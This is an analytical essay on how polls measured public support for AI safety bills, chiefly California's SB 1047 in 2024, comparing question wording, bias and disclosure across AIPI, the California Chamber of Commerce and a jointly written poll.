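Advocates were still commissioning polls of this kind in 2026. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts about a proposal that would make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and face penalties if they failed to comply. Support was 75% and opposition 13%. Only 13% had heard a fair amount or more about the state's efforts, however, and an earlier question had raised the prospect of chemical, biological and nuclear harms. The AI company Anthropic, which favours such rules, paid for the poll, and GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported its release three days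 before the state Senate was due to debate the measure. The poll also found 77% support for fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the companies would pay those, so the result is little guide to how voters would view costs to the public. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, used much more loaded wording in May, when it polled the districts of two members of Congress working on a federal bill to override state AI laws. In the California district of the Republican Jay Obernolte, Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) told 866 likely primary voters that the bill would "weaken or water down" laws protecting people from dangers that included "massive loss to human life". Only 16% wanted Congress to weaken those laws, while 56% wanted to keep them and 29% were unsure. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to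 Weaken AI Laws* (2026) puts opposition to weakening such laws at 63% in the Massachusetts district of the Democrat Lori Trahan. Both figures are well below the 77% of May 2024, so more alarming language does not guarantee a bigger majority, at least when the question also names the voters' own representative.

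## The AI Policy Institute's three polls in the summer of 2024

The bill's sponsors asked about SB 1047 without mentioning any objection to it. AIPI gave its respondents arguments from both sides and still found majority support for the bill, at 59% in July 2024, 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The July poll is the most informative because AIPI asked the same people fifteen questions and published all the results, which varied a good deal.

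### An institute to "gauge and shape" opinion

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August 2023 with a national YouGov survey in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, Colson said the institute would advocate "a cautious approach".

In a note at the foot of its 2024 press releases, AIPI wrote that the AI field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It said that most voters wanted slower AI development, which gave politicians an incentive to support it, but that AI was still less prominent than other political issues. AIPI planned to use its polls to establish itself as an expert on AI safety and so build relationships with lawmakers.

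A pollster who hopes to persuade lawmakers as well as measure opinion has a reason to choose questions that produce big majorities and to put the biggest one in the headline. But AIPI also had a reason to be careful, since lawmakers who caught it slanting a question would have stopped trusting its polls.

AIPI worked hard to get its results into the news. Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* describes how the firm, which handled public relations for the launch, pitched the polls as exclusives when many journalists were new to the subject. AIPI also had links to the bill's supporters. Its earlier release, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, included a statement of aims from Encode Justice, which later sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode. AIPI now calls itself an independent research organisation, and Colson separately runs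 a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that supported the bill, helped publicise the July results. In the institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed that the campaign against the bill had had little effect. The poll could not show this, because none of its fifteen questions asked whether people had heard of SB 1047 or come across its opponents' arguments.

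AIPI's July topline does not name the companies that supplied its online panels. The poll's 5.2-point margin of error is that of a simple random sample of about 355 people, so weighting reduced the effective sample size by nearly two thirds from the 1,000 interviews. The early-August margin of 4.9 points corresponds to about 400 people. That is precise enough to establish a lead of 39 or 40 points, but not to say much about small groups of respondents.

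### The two cases in the July question

AIPI began its July question by saying that SB 1047 would require companies that develop advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave a case for the bill and a case against it. When The American Prospect quoted the same opening sentence from a later AIPI poll, it left out the two arguments, which makes the question look as one-sided as the one David Binder Research had asked in May.

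Supporters argued that people might use powerful future models for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, so California had to make sure that developers were taking appropriate precautions. Opponents argued that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of California, and that small developers and open-source developers (who release their models for others to use and modify) would suffer most. They also accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". The opponents' argument was slightly longer, at 55 words to 47, and came last.

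The supporters' case was nevertheless stronger. It paired a specific and frightening danger with a modest request. The opponents' case consisted mostly of predictions, with no explanation of why safety tests would make a company leave the state. The opponents' best reply could have been that the evidence for these dangers was too thin to justify a law, but a charge of fear mongering took its place. That charge gave respondents no reason to doubt the danger and may have made the opponents sound dismissive. AIPI left the charge out of the main question it later wrote with Dean Ball.

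Not everything in AIPI's question favoured the bill. It repeated the claim that small developers would suffer most without mentioning the supporters' obvious answer, that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. Real opponents did also accuse the bill's backers of exaggerating the risks. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI's choice of arguments was debatable, but that its question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments".

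The poll's description also made the bill sound milder than it was in July. The state could then have penalised a developer for breaking the bill's rules even if no harm had resulted, but respondents heard only about liability after a catastrophe for developers who had failed to take precautions. Some of the 59% might have hesitated over the wider power.

There is some evidence that the case AIPI wrote for the bill's opponents was too weak. AIPI also asked which side's arguments people agreed with more. In July, 20% opposed the bill and 16% sided with the opponents' arguments. In early August, 25% opposed it, but still only 16% sided with those arguments. So at least 9% of the early August respondents, more than a third of those against the bill, opposed it without preferring the case AIPI had written for their side.

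A better case against the bill would probably have won more people over, but persuading the undecided would not have been enough to create a majority against it. Even if every unsure respondent in July had opposed the bill, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by about 59% to 41%.

### How firm the July majority was

The size of the majority depended on what AIPI asked people to endorse. The table gives six results from the July poll. The last column leaves out everyone who was unsure.

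| What respondents favoured | For | Against | Not sure | For, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures for advanced models | 74% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| The bill | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| The supporters' arguments | 57% | 16% | 27% | 78% |
| A new state division to oversee compliance | 53% | 13% | 34% | 80% |
| Newsom signing the bill | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| Their legislators voting for the bill | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

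At least 12% of respondents said they supported the bill but did not say that their legislators should vote for it. That is a fifth of the bill's supporters. The same people answered both questions, so this gap cannot be due to differences between samples.

Few of these supporters seem to have turned against SB 1047. When AIPI asked Californians what their representatives should do about the bill, opposition was lower than on the question about the bill itself, and the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. On each of the four questions about the bill as a whole, between 75% and 79% of those who took a side favored it.

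Support may have fallen because people approved of safety testing but hesitated to say how a legislature should vote on a bill they had just learned about. That seems more likely than another possible explanation, that AIPI put off people who dislike regulation by calling SB 1047 an "AI regulation bill" when it asked about legislators and Newsom. If the word "regulation" had been the problem, support would probably have fallen most among Republicans, but it fell by only 5 points among them, from 44% to 39%, and by 15 among Democrats, from 71% to 56%.

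The high figures for some parts of the bill do not reliably show support for the whole. AIPI asked about safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", so opposing them meant opposing an effort to prevent danger. Liability for catastrophic harm got 70% support, but the question left out the condition that the developer had failed to take precautions. Support was lower for the parts that set up public institutions. The Frontier Model Division, which would handle oversight, got 53%, and the public computing platform got 54%, with 35% unsure. The platform's result fits YouGov's later finding that fewer people wanted Newsom to sign the bill when the question mentioned the platform.

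AIPI also asked respondents whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a state representative who supported the bill. Thirty-eight per cent said more likely, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. AIPI left this result out of its press release. In another question, 60% said the bill was "just right", rather than too aggressive or not aggressive enough. That question had no "not sure" option, although 38% had been unsure what their legislators should do, so some of the 60% probably just picked the middle answer.

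These findings don't mean that the bill's supporters understood too little to object. In AIPI's breakdown of the July results by group, college graduates favoured the bill by 63% to 19%, and people without a degree by 56% to 20%. Graduates were also less likely to be unsure. If people had supported the bill because they missed its drawbacks, graduates should have been more sceptical rather than slightly keener, although education is not the same as knowledge of AI policy.

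### Errors in the July release, and the tech workers

AIPI's press release for the July poll got several results wrong. It gave support for mandatory testing as 73%, but the topline has 67%; the 73% figure was for requiring an emergency shutdown. It gave tech workers' support for holding developers liable as 60%, but the breakdown has 73%. It also described support for the bill as "even higher" among Democrats and independents, although the 51% among independents was 8 points below the overall figure. The release left out the main question's result for Republicans, who favoured the bill by 44% to 33%. Carelessness is a better explanation than a plan to inflate the numbers, because one of the errors made the bill look less popular than it was. The topline is still the more reliable source for quoting the poll.

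AIPI put tech workers, who supported the bill by 64% to 17%, in the headline of its release. Everyone else supported it by 58% to 20%. Wiener made a similar claim in late August, when a California State Senate press release described tech workers as "even more likely" than the general public to support SB 1047.

The July poll is weak evidence for this. Comparing the overall results with those for tech workers and for everyone else suggests that only about a tenth of the sample, or roughly 100 people, worked in tech. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and AIPI's weighting makes it wider. The tech workers' answers were also erratic. While 64% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, only 46% wanted their legislators to vote for it, one point less than among other respondents. The new oversight division had the support of 71% of tech workers and 51% of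 others, but mandatory testing had the support of 60% of tech workers and 68% of others. The results do suggest that tech workers were not united against the bill, even though much of their industry was fighting it.

### Anthropic's amendments

By early August, the argument in Sacramento had moved from whether to pass SB 1047 to what should be in it. Anthropic had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic wanted to limit civil penalties to violations that led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove the planned Frontier Model Division and the requirement that cloud computing companies check on customers who bought large amounts of computing power.

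In AIPI's poll of 4 and 5 August, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. The institute then asked about several of the disputed provisions, and on each one more people preferred the bill as it stood.

| Issue | Keep the bill as it was | Change it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | 55% | 23% |
| Enforcement before any harm | 69% | 17% |
| Broad whistleblower protections | 69% | 17% |
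| The Frontier Model Division | 56% | 16% |
| No redactions in published safety plans | 51% | 25% |

The question on enforcement, at least as AIPI summarised it, misstated Anthropic's position. Respondents chose between enforcing safety standards before harm occurred and "Anthropic's proposed framework", under which companies would be liable only after a catastrophe. But Anthropic had proposed keeping penalties for an imminent risk as well. Someone who wanted the state to step in before a disaster could have accepted that proposal but would have had to reject the version in the poll. AIPI's release paraphrases its questions, so the original wording may have been closer to Anthropic's letter. Even so, the 69% does not show that voters rejected the company's actual position.

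In its question about the bill's overall strictness, AIPI attached a reason to each answer. People who wanted to keep the bill as it was also had to agree that AI was growing more powerful and that this called for a "safety first approach". People who wanted a less strict bill had to agree that it went too far and might have a chilling effect on innovation. Respondents who put safety first but thought some of the bill's rules were badly designed had no good answer to choose. This was roughly the position of a company offering to support the bill with changes.

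The whistleblower question compared "broad" protections, which would cover contractors and any safety concern, with "narrow" ones, which would cover only direct employees and violations of the company's safety policy. Most people will prefer more protection for whistleblowers unless they hear about the possible drawbacks. The closest result was on redactions, where respondents may have seen for themselves why a company would want to keep some details private. For example, a published safety plan could help a rival or an attacker.

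The result for the Frontier Model Division is the most convincing. AIPI asked a simple question, whether the division should stay in the bill or come out, and net support was 40 points, the same as in July. Respondents were not very enthusiastic about a new state body, but few objected to it.

Colson read much more into the poll. He said that Californians "oppose Anthropic's attempts to water it down" and that there was an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger bill. Voters would need to have thought about redaction rules to give a mandate on them, and in July more than a third of respondents had been unsure whether the bill should pass at all. The August answers are better evidence of a general preference for strict rules when the alternative is a concession to an AI company. Part of that preference may have come from the distrust of AI companies seen in the May poll, so it would matter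 whether respondents heard Anthropic's name, but the release does not make this clear.

Ten days after the poll, Wiener amended the bill, making many of the changes that AIPI had said voters rejected, including the limit on civil penalties. He relied partly on Anthropic's advice, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

### Two results of 70%

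AIPI's third poll, which The American Prospect called "just-released" on 28 August, found 70% support for SB 1047. In the early-August poll, 70% of respondents sided with the supporters' arguments, but 65% supported the bill itself. That poll also found 80% support for making developers liable for catastrophic harm. The opinion piece in The Guardian later cited the 80% figure to show how popular the bill's core was, but it measures support for liability alone and is 15 points higher than support for the bill in the same poll.

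When the bill was about to reach Newsom's desk, AIPI headlined its release on the third poll with a warning that Californians would blame him for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed it. But to answer a question about blame, people have to imagine that the catastrophe has already happened, and after a disaster almost any decision not to prevent it looks bad. The result is little evidence of whether voters would punish a veto if nothing went wrong, and in July nearly half had said that a representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote.

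The 70% result does not show whether Californians liked the amended bill at least as much as the original, because AIPI described SB 1047 in the same words as in July, as a bill that required safety tests and made careless developers liable for catastrophes. That description had never mentioned the Frontier Model Division or the penalties for violations that caused no harm, both of which the amendments removed, so it fitted the amended bill as well as the original, if not better.

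## The California Chamber of Commerce poll

The California Chamber of Commerce's poll was the only major one to describe only the drawbacks of SB 1047, and some of the drawbacks it described did not apply to the bill. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online for the Chamber from 9 to 12 August 2024 and found 28% in support of the bill, 46% opposed and 26% neutral. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%.

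### Jobs and investment first

Rosenblatt published five questions in order, and the one about the bill came fourth. Respondents first said how much they had heard recently about AI, with 42% saying a lot and 45% saying some. None of the five questions asked whether they had heard of SB 1047. They then gave their general view of AI, which was positive for 33%, negative for 26% and neutral for 37%. Rosenblatt wrote that voters "generally feel positive" about AI, although two thirds had not chosen that answer.

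The third question was more promotional. Respondents read that California had long led the world in high technology and that many people believed AI would improve consumers' lives. They also read that experts estimated AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Bold Decision then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

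Rosenblatt did not name the experts, and the jobs figure is hard to believe. KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword* cites a business group's count of about 1.4 million jobs in the state's whole tech industry in November 2023. AI would have had to create nearly eight times that number in five years.

These figures mattered because the next question included a warning that companies might leave California, "taking investment and jobs away", and respondents had just read how much investment and how many jobs were supposedly at stake. Earlier questions can shift later answers, as the experiment with communist reporters showed. Nobody can say how much they did here, because Bold Decision published no results from a group that skipped the third question.

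### The bill in the question and the bill on paper

Bold Decision told respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" could be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people say burdensome regulations like this one could drive companies out of the state or the country. It then asked respondents whether, "given everything you just read", they supported or opposed "a proposal like SB 1047".

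Bold Decision gave respondents no argument for the bill and did not explain its purpose. It did not mention safety tests, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The word "safe" first appeared in the fifth question, on whether federal or state government should set AI policy, after respondents had given their opinion of the bill.

When Bold Decision conducted its interviews, the current version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was that of 3 July. The table compares the poll question with that version and with the final text of late August.

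| In the question | Text of 3 July | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| A new state regulatory agency | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board, both inside an existing agency | No division, but a nine-member board |
| Small startup companies | Developers whose training run takes more than 10²⁶ operations and costs over $100 million, or who modify such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, but the modification must also cost over $10 million |
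| Fines of tens of millions of dollars | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then up to 30% for later violations | The same percentages |
| For not implementing officials' orders | For breaching duties set out in the bill | For breaching those duties, if this causes harm or an imminent threat |

The claim about the agency was the most accurate. The Frontier Model Division would have been new, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as overseeing developers' safety programmes and risk assessments. But the phrase "determine how AI models can be developed" exaggerated its powers. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly reports, published guidance, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and updated the computing thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. The bill required developers to "consider"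 the guidance but did not require them to follow it. Opponents could fairly reply that a company would be unwise to ignore guidance that might count against it in court.

Three days after the interviews ended, Wiener removed the Division from the bill, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The bill kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. The description of a new agency was therefore less accurate by the end of August, but it still had some basis.

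The claim about small startups was wrong under both versions, because a startup that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model is not small. Two law firms that advised businesses on the bill, and had no obvious reason to play down its reach, read it the same way. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) advised that startups were less likely to feel its effects, at least in the near term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) concluded that even the large models of the time probably fell below the computing threshold.

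The Chamber's best defence on this point is the rule for companies that modify, or "fine-tune", someone else's model. In July that rule had a computing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations but no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching the threshold would cost $30 million, still a lot for a small startup. But as computing became cheaper, smaller companies could have reached the threshold, at least until the state updated it. The final text solved this problem by adding a $10 million minimum.

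Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said that potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of SB 1047 was that it directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics. The Chamber itself had described the bill differently in an article from the week the interviews began, writing that it placed requirements on "frontier AI developers".

A more serious argument about startups concerned their access to open models rather than fines. The same article quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who warned that the bill would hurt "little tech" and academic researchers because they build on models that other developers release openly. If large developers became more cautious about releasing models, startups could suffer without being fined. Bold Decision could have put that argument to respondents in one sentence, and supporters would have found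 it much harder to dismiss.

### How large the fines could have been

The bill tied its maximum fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. For a model that cost $100 million, the minimum for the bill to apply, the calculation is simple:

- First violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- Each later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

The phrase "tens of millions" was therefore accurate for a repeat violation. For a first violation, the fine could have reached $20 million only if the computing had cost at least $200 million. Courts could also have awarded damages on top of the fine.

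However, this formula contradicts the claim about small startups. If the bill had covered a startup that spent $1 million on training, the maximum fine would have been $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one. A company could face a fine of tens of millions of dollars only if it had spent far more than that on computing.

Neither version provided for "orders from state bureaucrats". The July text's list of the Division's tasks did not include giving orders to developers. To collect a fine, the Attorney General would have had to sue and persuade a court that the developer had breached a duty in the law itself. Under the July text, a breach could be enough even if nobody was harmed. Bold Decision did not mention this valid ground for objection.

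The warning about companies leaving fairly reported what opponents were saying, though the word "burdensome" presented their conclusion as a fact. But moving the head office to Texas would not have exempted a company that still did business in California. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they did not believe companies would leave, and one called the idea "complete nonsense".

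Denise Davis defended the poll for the Chamber. She told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. Those passages do support the size of the fines in the question, but they limit the fines to developers of very expensive models. The July text also mentions startups, in a finding that the state should help them get access to computing power.

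The 46% therefore measures opposition to a law under which officials could fine small startups for disobeying orders. A person could oppose that law and still favour SB 1047. In a real campaign, voters would have heard supporters' replies as well as opponents' exaggerations, so the poll would have been an imperfect preview of how they would react to a hostile campaign, had the Chamber presented it as one.

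It is more surprising that 28% supported the bill after reading this description. The Democratic strategist who defended AIPI's question in The American Prospect called this one "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition was not higher. Some supporters may have wanted almost any regulation of AI. Many of the 28% may also have been among the 26% who held a negative view of AI, but Rosenblatt's memo has no breakdown that would confirm this. Others may have noticed the slant and discounted the description.

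### From newsletter to "push poll"

The Chamber promoted the poll just before the Assembly voted on 28 August, more than two weeks after the interviews. In *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, an article for The American Prospect, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reported that the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter, which many people in state politics read, before publishing the full results. He wrote that the Chamber "quietly added" them in the afternoon or evening. Lovely had obtained the poll question and printed it in full. The newsletter's writers did not reply to his inquiries before his article was published.

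Lovely's account is critical of the industry, and he had to correct an earlier version that wrongly suggested a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had seen the poll data early. Lovely also implied that Politico's item acknowledged other polls with very different results, so its readers had some warning.

Politico had treated the other side's poll in much the same way two months earlier. Its *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047 and said the poll was for the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill. But respondents had heard about an unnamed proposal, with no mention of its costs.

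Rosenblatt's memo made the Chamber's result look even stronger by stating that likely voters "express great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 might hamper innovation and damage jobs and the economy. None of the five published questions asked whether voters had this concern. The warning about jobs came from Bold Decision, but Rosenblatt attributed it to the voters who had read it.

Wiener called the question the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". She pointed out that the Chamber had failed to get a majority against the bill even with such leading questions.

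### Push polls and message tests

"Push poll" has a narrower meaning among pollsters than in political arguments. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), pollsters' main professional body in the United States, defines a push poll as political telemarketing disguised as research. The caller aims to persuade large numbers of voters, and their answers hardly matter. Typical signs are a few questions about a single candidate or issue, descriptions that are all negative or all positive, a false or missing company name, and thousands of calls to people who are not a random sample.

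AAPOR considers message tests legitimate, even when they try out harsh arguments. A typical test has a random sample of 400 to 1,500 respondents. It includes more than a few questions, which cover more than one candidate or both sides of an issue. Interviewers identify the firm making the calls and collect details such as age and education. AAPOR warns that these criteria have exceptions.

Wiener's charge that the Chamber's poll was a push poll was wrong in the strict sense, although the poll shared some features with push polls. All five published questions were about AI, and the description of the bill was entirely negative. But 1,005 people are far too few to sway opinion in a state the size of California, SB 1047 was not on the ballot, and Rosenblatt put his name and his firm's name on the results. Bold Decision was collecting answers for the Chamber to use, whereas a push poll is meant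 to influence the people it contacts.

His complaint about the question itself was much stronger. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, notes that serious polls can include "push" questions, even ones with incorrect information, without becoming campaign advocacy. That description fits the Chamber's poll better than the headline on Lovely's article does. In a 2005 discussion on a mailing list archived by AAPOR, the pollster John Nienstedt remarked that people usually saw the opposition throw "push poll" around as a negative charge.

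Message testing is a legitimate kind of survey, but AAPOR still asks whether a message test contains false or misleading statements and whether it treats respondents with fairness and respect. The claims about small startups and bureaucrats' orders fail on the first point. The sponsors' May poll was more accurate, with only small errors, but it described the bill in entirely positive terms, which AAPOR also lists as a warning sign.

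The Chamber's poll was of limited use even as a message test. To measure how much an argument changes opinion, a pollster needs to know what people thought before hearing it, or what a similar group thinks without hearing it. David Binder Research asked people for their opinion before and after giving them more information. Bold Decision published only one measurement, taken after the arguments, so no one could tell from it how many people the arguments had persuaded.

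The larger problem was that the Chamber released the result without the question. A campaign can learn a lot from a private message test, but the public may mistake the same number for a measure of ordinary opinion. The Chamber's release risked misleading the legislators and journalists who read it, whereas a push poll misleads the people who answer it. The practice of releasing message-test results long predates SB 1047. In Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010), a pollster complained about a publicly released campaign memo that presented such results out of context.

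### What the pollster disclosed

AAPOR's code of ethics has separate disclosure rules meant to prevent this. When members publish a result, they are supposed to disclose who paid for the survey, the exact wording of the questions, and any earlier material that could have influenced the answers. They must also disclose how they recruited the sample, when they interviewed people, and how they weighted the data. The code does not bind pollsters outside the association, but it is a reasonable standard for judging any published poll.

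The Chamber's release met part of this standard. Rosenblatt's memo gives the dates, the sample size, the use of online interviews and the full wording of five questions, including the one about 11 million jobs. He called these five "key highlights", so the poll may have included others. The memo does not name the Chamber as the client, identify the source of the online respondents or mention weighting. David Binder Research's memo for the other side also omits its client's name and the extra information behind its 82% result, and it discloses less of its question wording than the Chamber's memo does.

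The Chamber's most serious lapse was releasing the poll's result before its wording. Readers of Politico's newsletter could not look up the question and see that it mentioned small startups and bureaucrats. The delay lasted only hours, but it mattered because the Assembly was about to vote.

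## The question written jointly by a supporter and a critic

By September 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 had accused each other of asking slanted poll questions. To try to resolve this dispute, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions for its next poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September and found that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. In its early August poll, which Ball did not help write, the figures were 65% and 25%.

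### Ball's case against the bill

Accounts differ on what prompted the collaboration, though they could both be true. AIPI wrote in its release that the poll came after criticism of earlier research showing widespread support for the bill. The release did not name the critics or include any comment from Ball on the criticism or the result. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, described the joint poll as their answer to the Chamber of Commerce's poll.

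Ball opposed the bill but was on good terms with some of the people behind it. In August he discussed it with Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host thanked Ball for recognising how much the amendments had improved the bill.

His objections are clearest in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) released five days after the veto. His main objection concerned open-source models. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT, but Meta, which releases its models openly, cannot see what people do with copies they download and retrain. A law that holds developers responsible for disasters therefore makes releasing an open model riskier than keeping it closed. Ball said he found it "very hard to imagine" how the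 bill could be compatible with open versions of the far more capable systems he expected in three or four years. Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, mentioned a related worry that without open models, a few companies could control the whole field.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to deal with risks early without unduly burdening people who build on open models. He pointed to the $10 million minimum for companies that modify a model, and to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". Ball acknowledged that the drafters had dropped the shutdown requirement for open models, but thought the basic conflict remained.

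Ball also thought the bill was vague. He said the technology was changing so fast that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant in practice, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. He would have preferred a federal law. But he liked some of the bill's ideas, and suggested that audits, whistleblower protections and transparency about safety plans might work as separate laws.

### Agreeing on the words before seeing the numbers

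Astral Codex Ten called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research designed jointly by people who disagree. In an ordinary poll, one side writes the questions and publishes the result, and then the other side objects to the wording. The objection may be right, but critics who dislike a result can nearly always find a word to blame, and nobody can tell whether they would have objected to the same word if the result had favored them.

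If both sides must approve the wording before the interviews start, each can block a phrase it thinks is unfair, and neither knows yet which side the wording will hurt. A critic who later blames the wording has to explain why they approved it.

A pollster working alone can't show that both sides accept the questions, however careful the wording. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had warned against letting federal law override state AI laws, tried to make every question in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* as neutral as possible. Several respondents still complained that the survey was biased in favour of the AI industry. They may have been wrong, but no one from the other side had approved the questions.

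AIPI did not explain how Colson and Ball settled their disagreements, or whether either had a formal veto. Ball helped with the questions, but that does not show that he endorsed the way AIPI presented the answers. AIPI headlined its release with the claim that "2.5x" more voters supported the bill than opposed it. That ratio comes from the question most favourable to the bill; on the least favourable question about it, the ratio was less than 1.5 to 1.

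### What changed from the July question

Colson and Ball kept AIPI's case for the bill almost word for word. They rewrote nearly everything else.

| Part of the question | AIPI in July | Colson and Ball in September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the bill | Senate Bill 1047 | SB 1047, with its full title |
| Developers' duties | Safety tests | Safety protocols, audits and certifying compliance |
| New state body | Not mentioned | A state board to regulate the models |
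| Enforcement | Liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had not taken precautions | Civil actions by the Attorney General for violations |
| Case for the bill | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need for precautions | The same |
| Case against the bill | Lost innovation, red tape, companies leaving, fear mongering, harm to small and open-source developers | Power concentrating in the AI industry, mainly through harm to open-source AI |
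| Which case came first | For | Against |

In July, respondents learned from the first sentence that the bill was about catastrophes and careless developers. In September, the description covered only how the regulation would work, and respondents did not hear about any danger until the supporters' argument. The only earlier hint was the phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation" in the bill's full title, which is accurate but flattering.

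The errors in the new description made the bill sound tougher than it was. As Calvin explained on The Cognitive Revolution, the state's binding rules would have applied only to auditors, not to the models themselves. The question also left out the August limit on civil penalties. Still, in the veto message that Zvi reprinted, Newsom similarly described the board as a state entity to "oversee the development" of large models.

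The two arguments were now almost the same length, with 37 words against the bill and 39 for it. The case against also included opponents' view that open-source AI was essential even for research into making AI safer, which gave people who cared about safety a reason to hesitate.

But the new case against the bill was harder to follow. To find it convincing, a respondent needed some idea of what open-source AI is, why a safety law would harm it, and why that harm would give a few companies more power. The question explained none of this in detail. It also no longer included the warning that employers might leave the state, which needs no explanation. Ball's case seems to be the one that worried people who worked on AI policy, and a different case might have moved more voters.

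Putting the opponents' argument first did not clearly help them either. Just before answering, respondents read the supporters' argument that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and that California had to ensure developers took precautions. Pollsters can offset the effect of order by reversing it for half the sample, but AIPI did not report doing so.

### How far support fell

AIPI published results for five questions from the joint poll. The table lists them, along with the share who chose neither side, calculated by subtracting the shares for the two sides from 100 percent.

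| Question | Favourable to the bill or to state action | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Whose arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Which side, given who supports and opposes the bill? | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Greater worry: malicious use of AI, or concentrated power? | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Should California lead if Congress does not act, or only the federal government regulate? | 47% | 34% | 19% |

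The change in support since early August, from 65% to 62%, is smaller than either poll's margin of error, so the rewritten question made no measurable difference overall. But the drier description may have reduced support for the bill, and removing the warning about companies leaving may have offset that loss.

The national poll for Economic Security Project Action, which used a one-sided question and finished on the day the joint poll began, found 78% support and 12% opposition. Opposition was twice as high in the joint poll, although the share with no opinion was only about 3 points higher. The samples differed, but the comparison suggests some people turn against the bill when they hear a reason to oppose it.

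Ball's additions appear in the question about arguments. In August, according to AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, only 16% sided with opponents, whose case still included the charge of fear mongering. In September, 28% did, while the share siding with supporters fell from 70% to 54%. Besides raising open-source AI, the opponents' case in September held that AI laws should focus on harms already happening and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. Slightly more people in September preferred the opponents' arguments than opposed the bill, the reverse of August.

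So AIPI's earlier polls had understated how persuasive the case against SB 1047 could be, but judging by this poll, they had not overstated support for the bill by much.

Support was lowest when respondents heard who was on each side. AIPI listed the supporters as most of the California legislature, The Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the state council of a large service workers' union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House; London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco; academic and civil society organisations; and many AI start-ups and investors. AIPI also gave each side's reasons, so the names alone may not explain the lower support.

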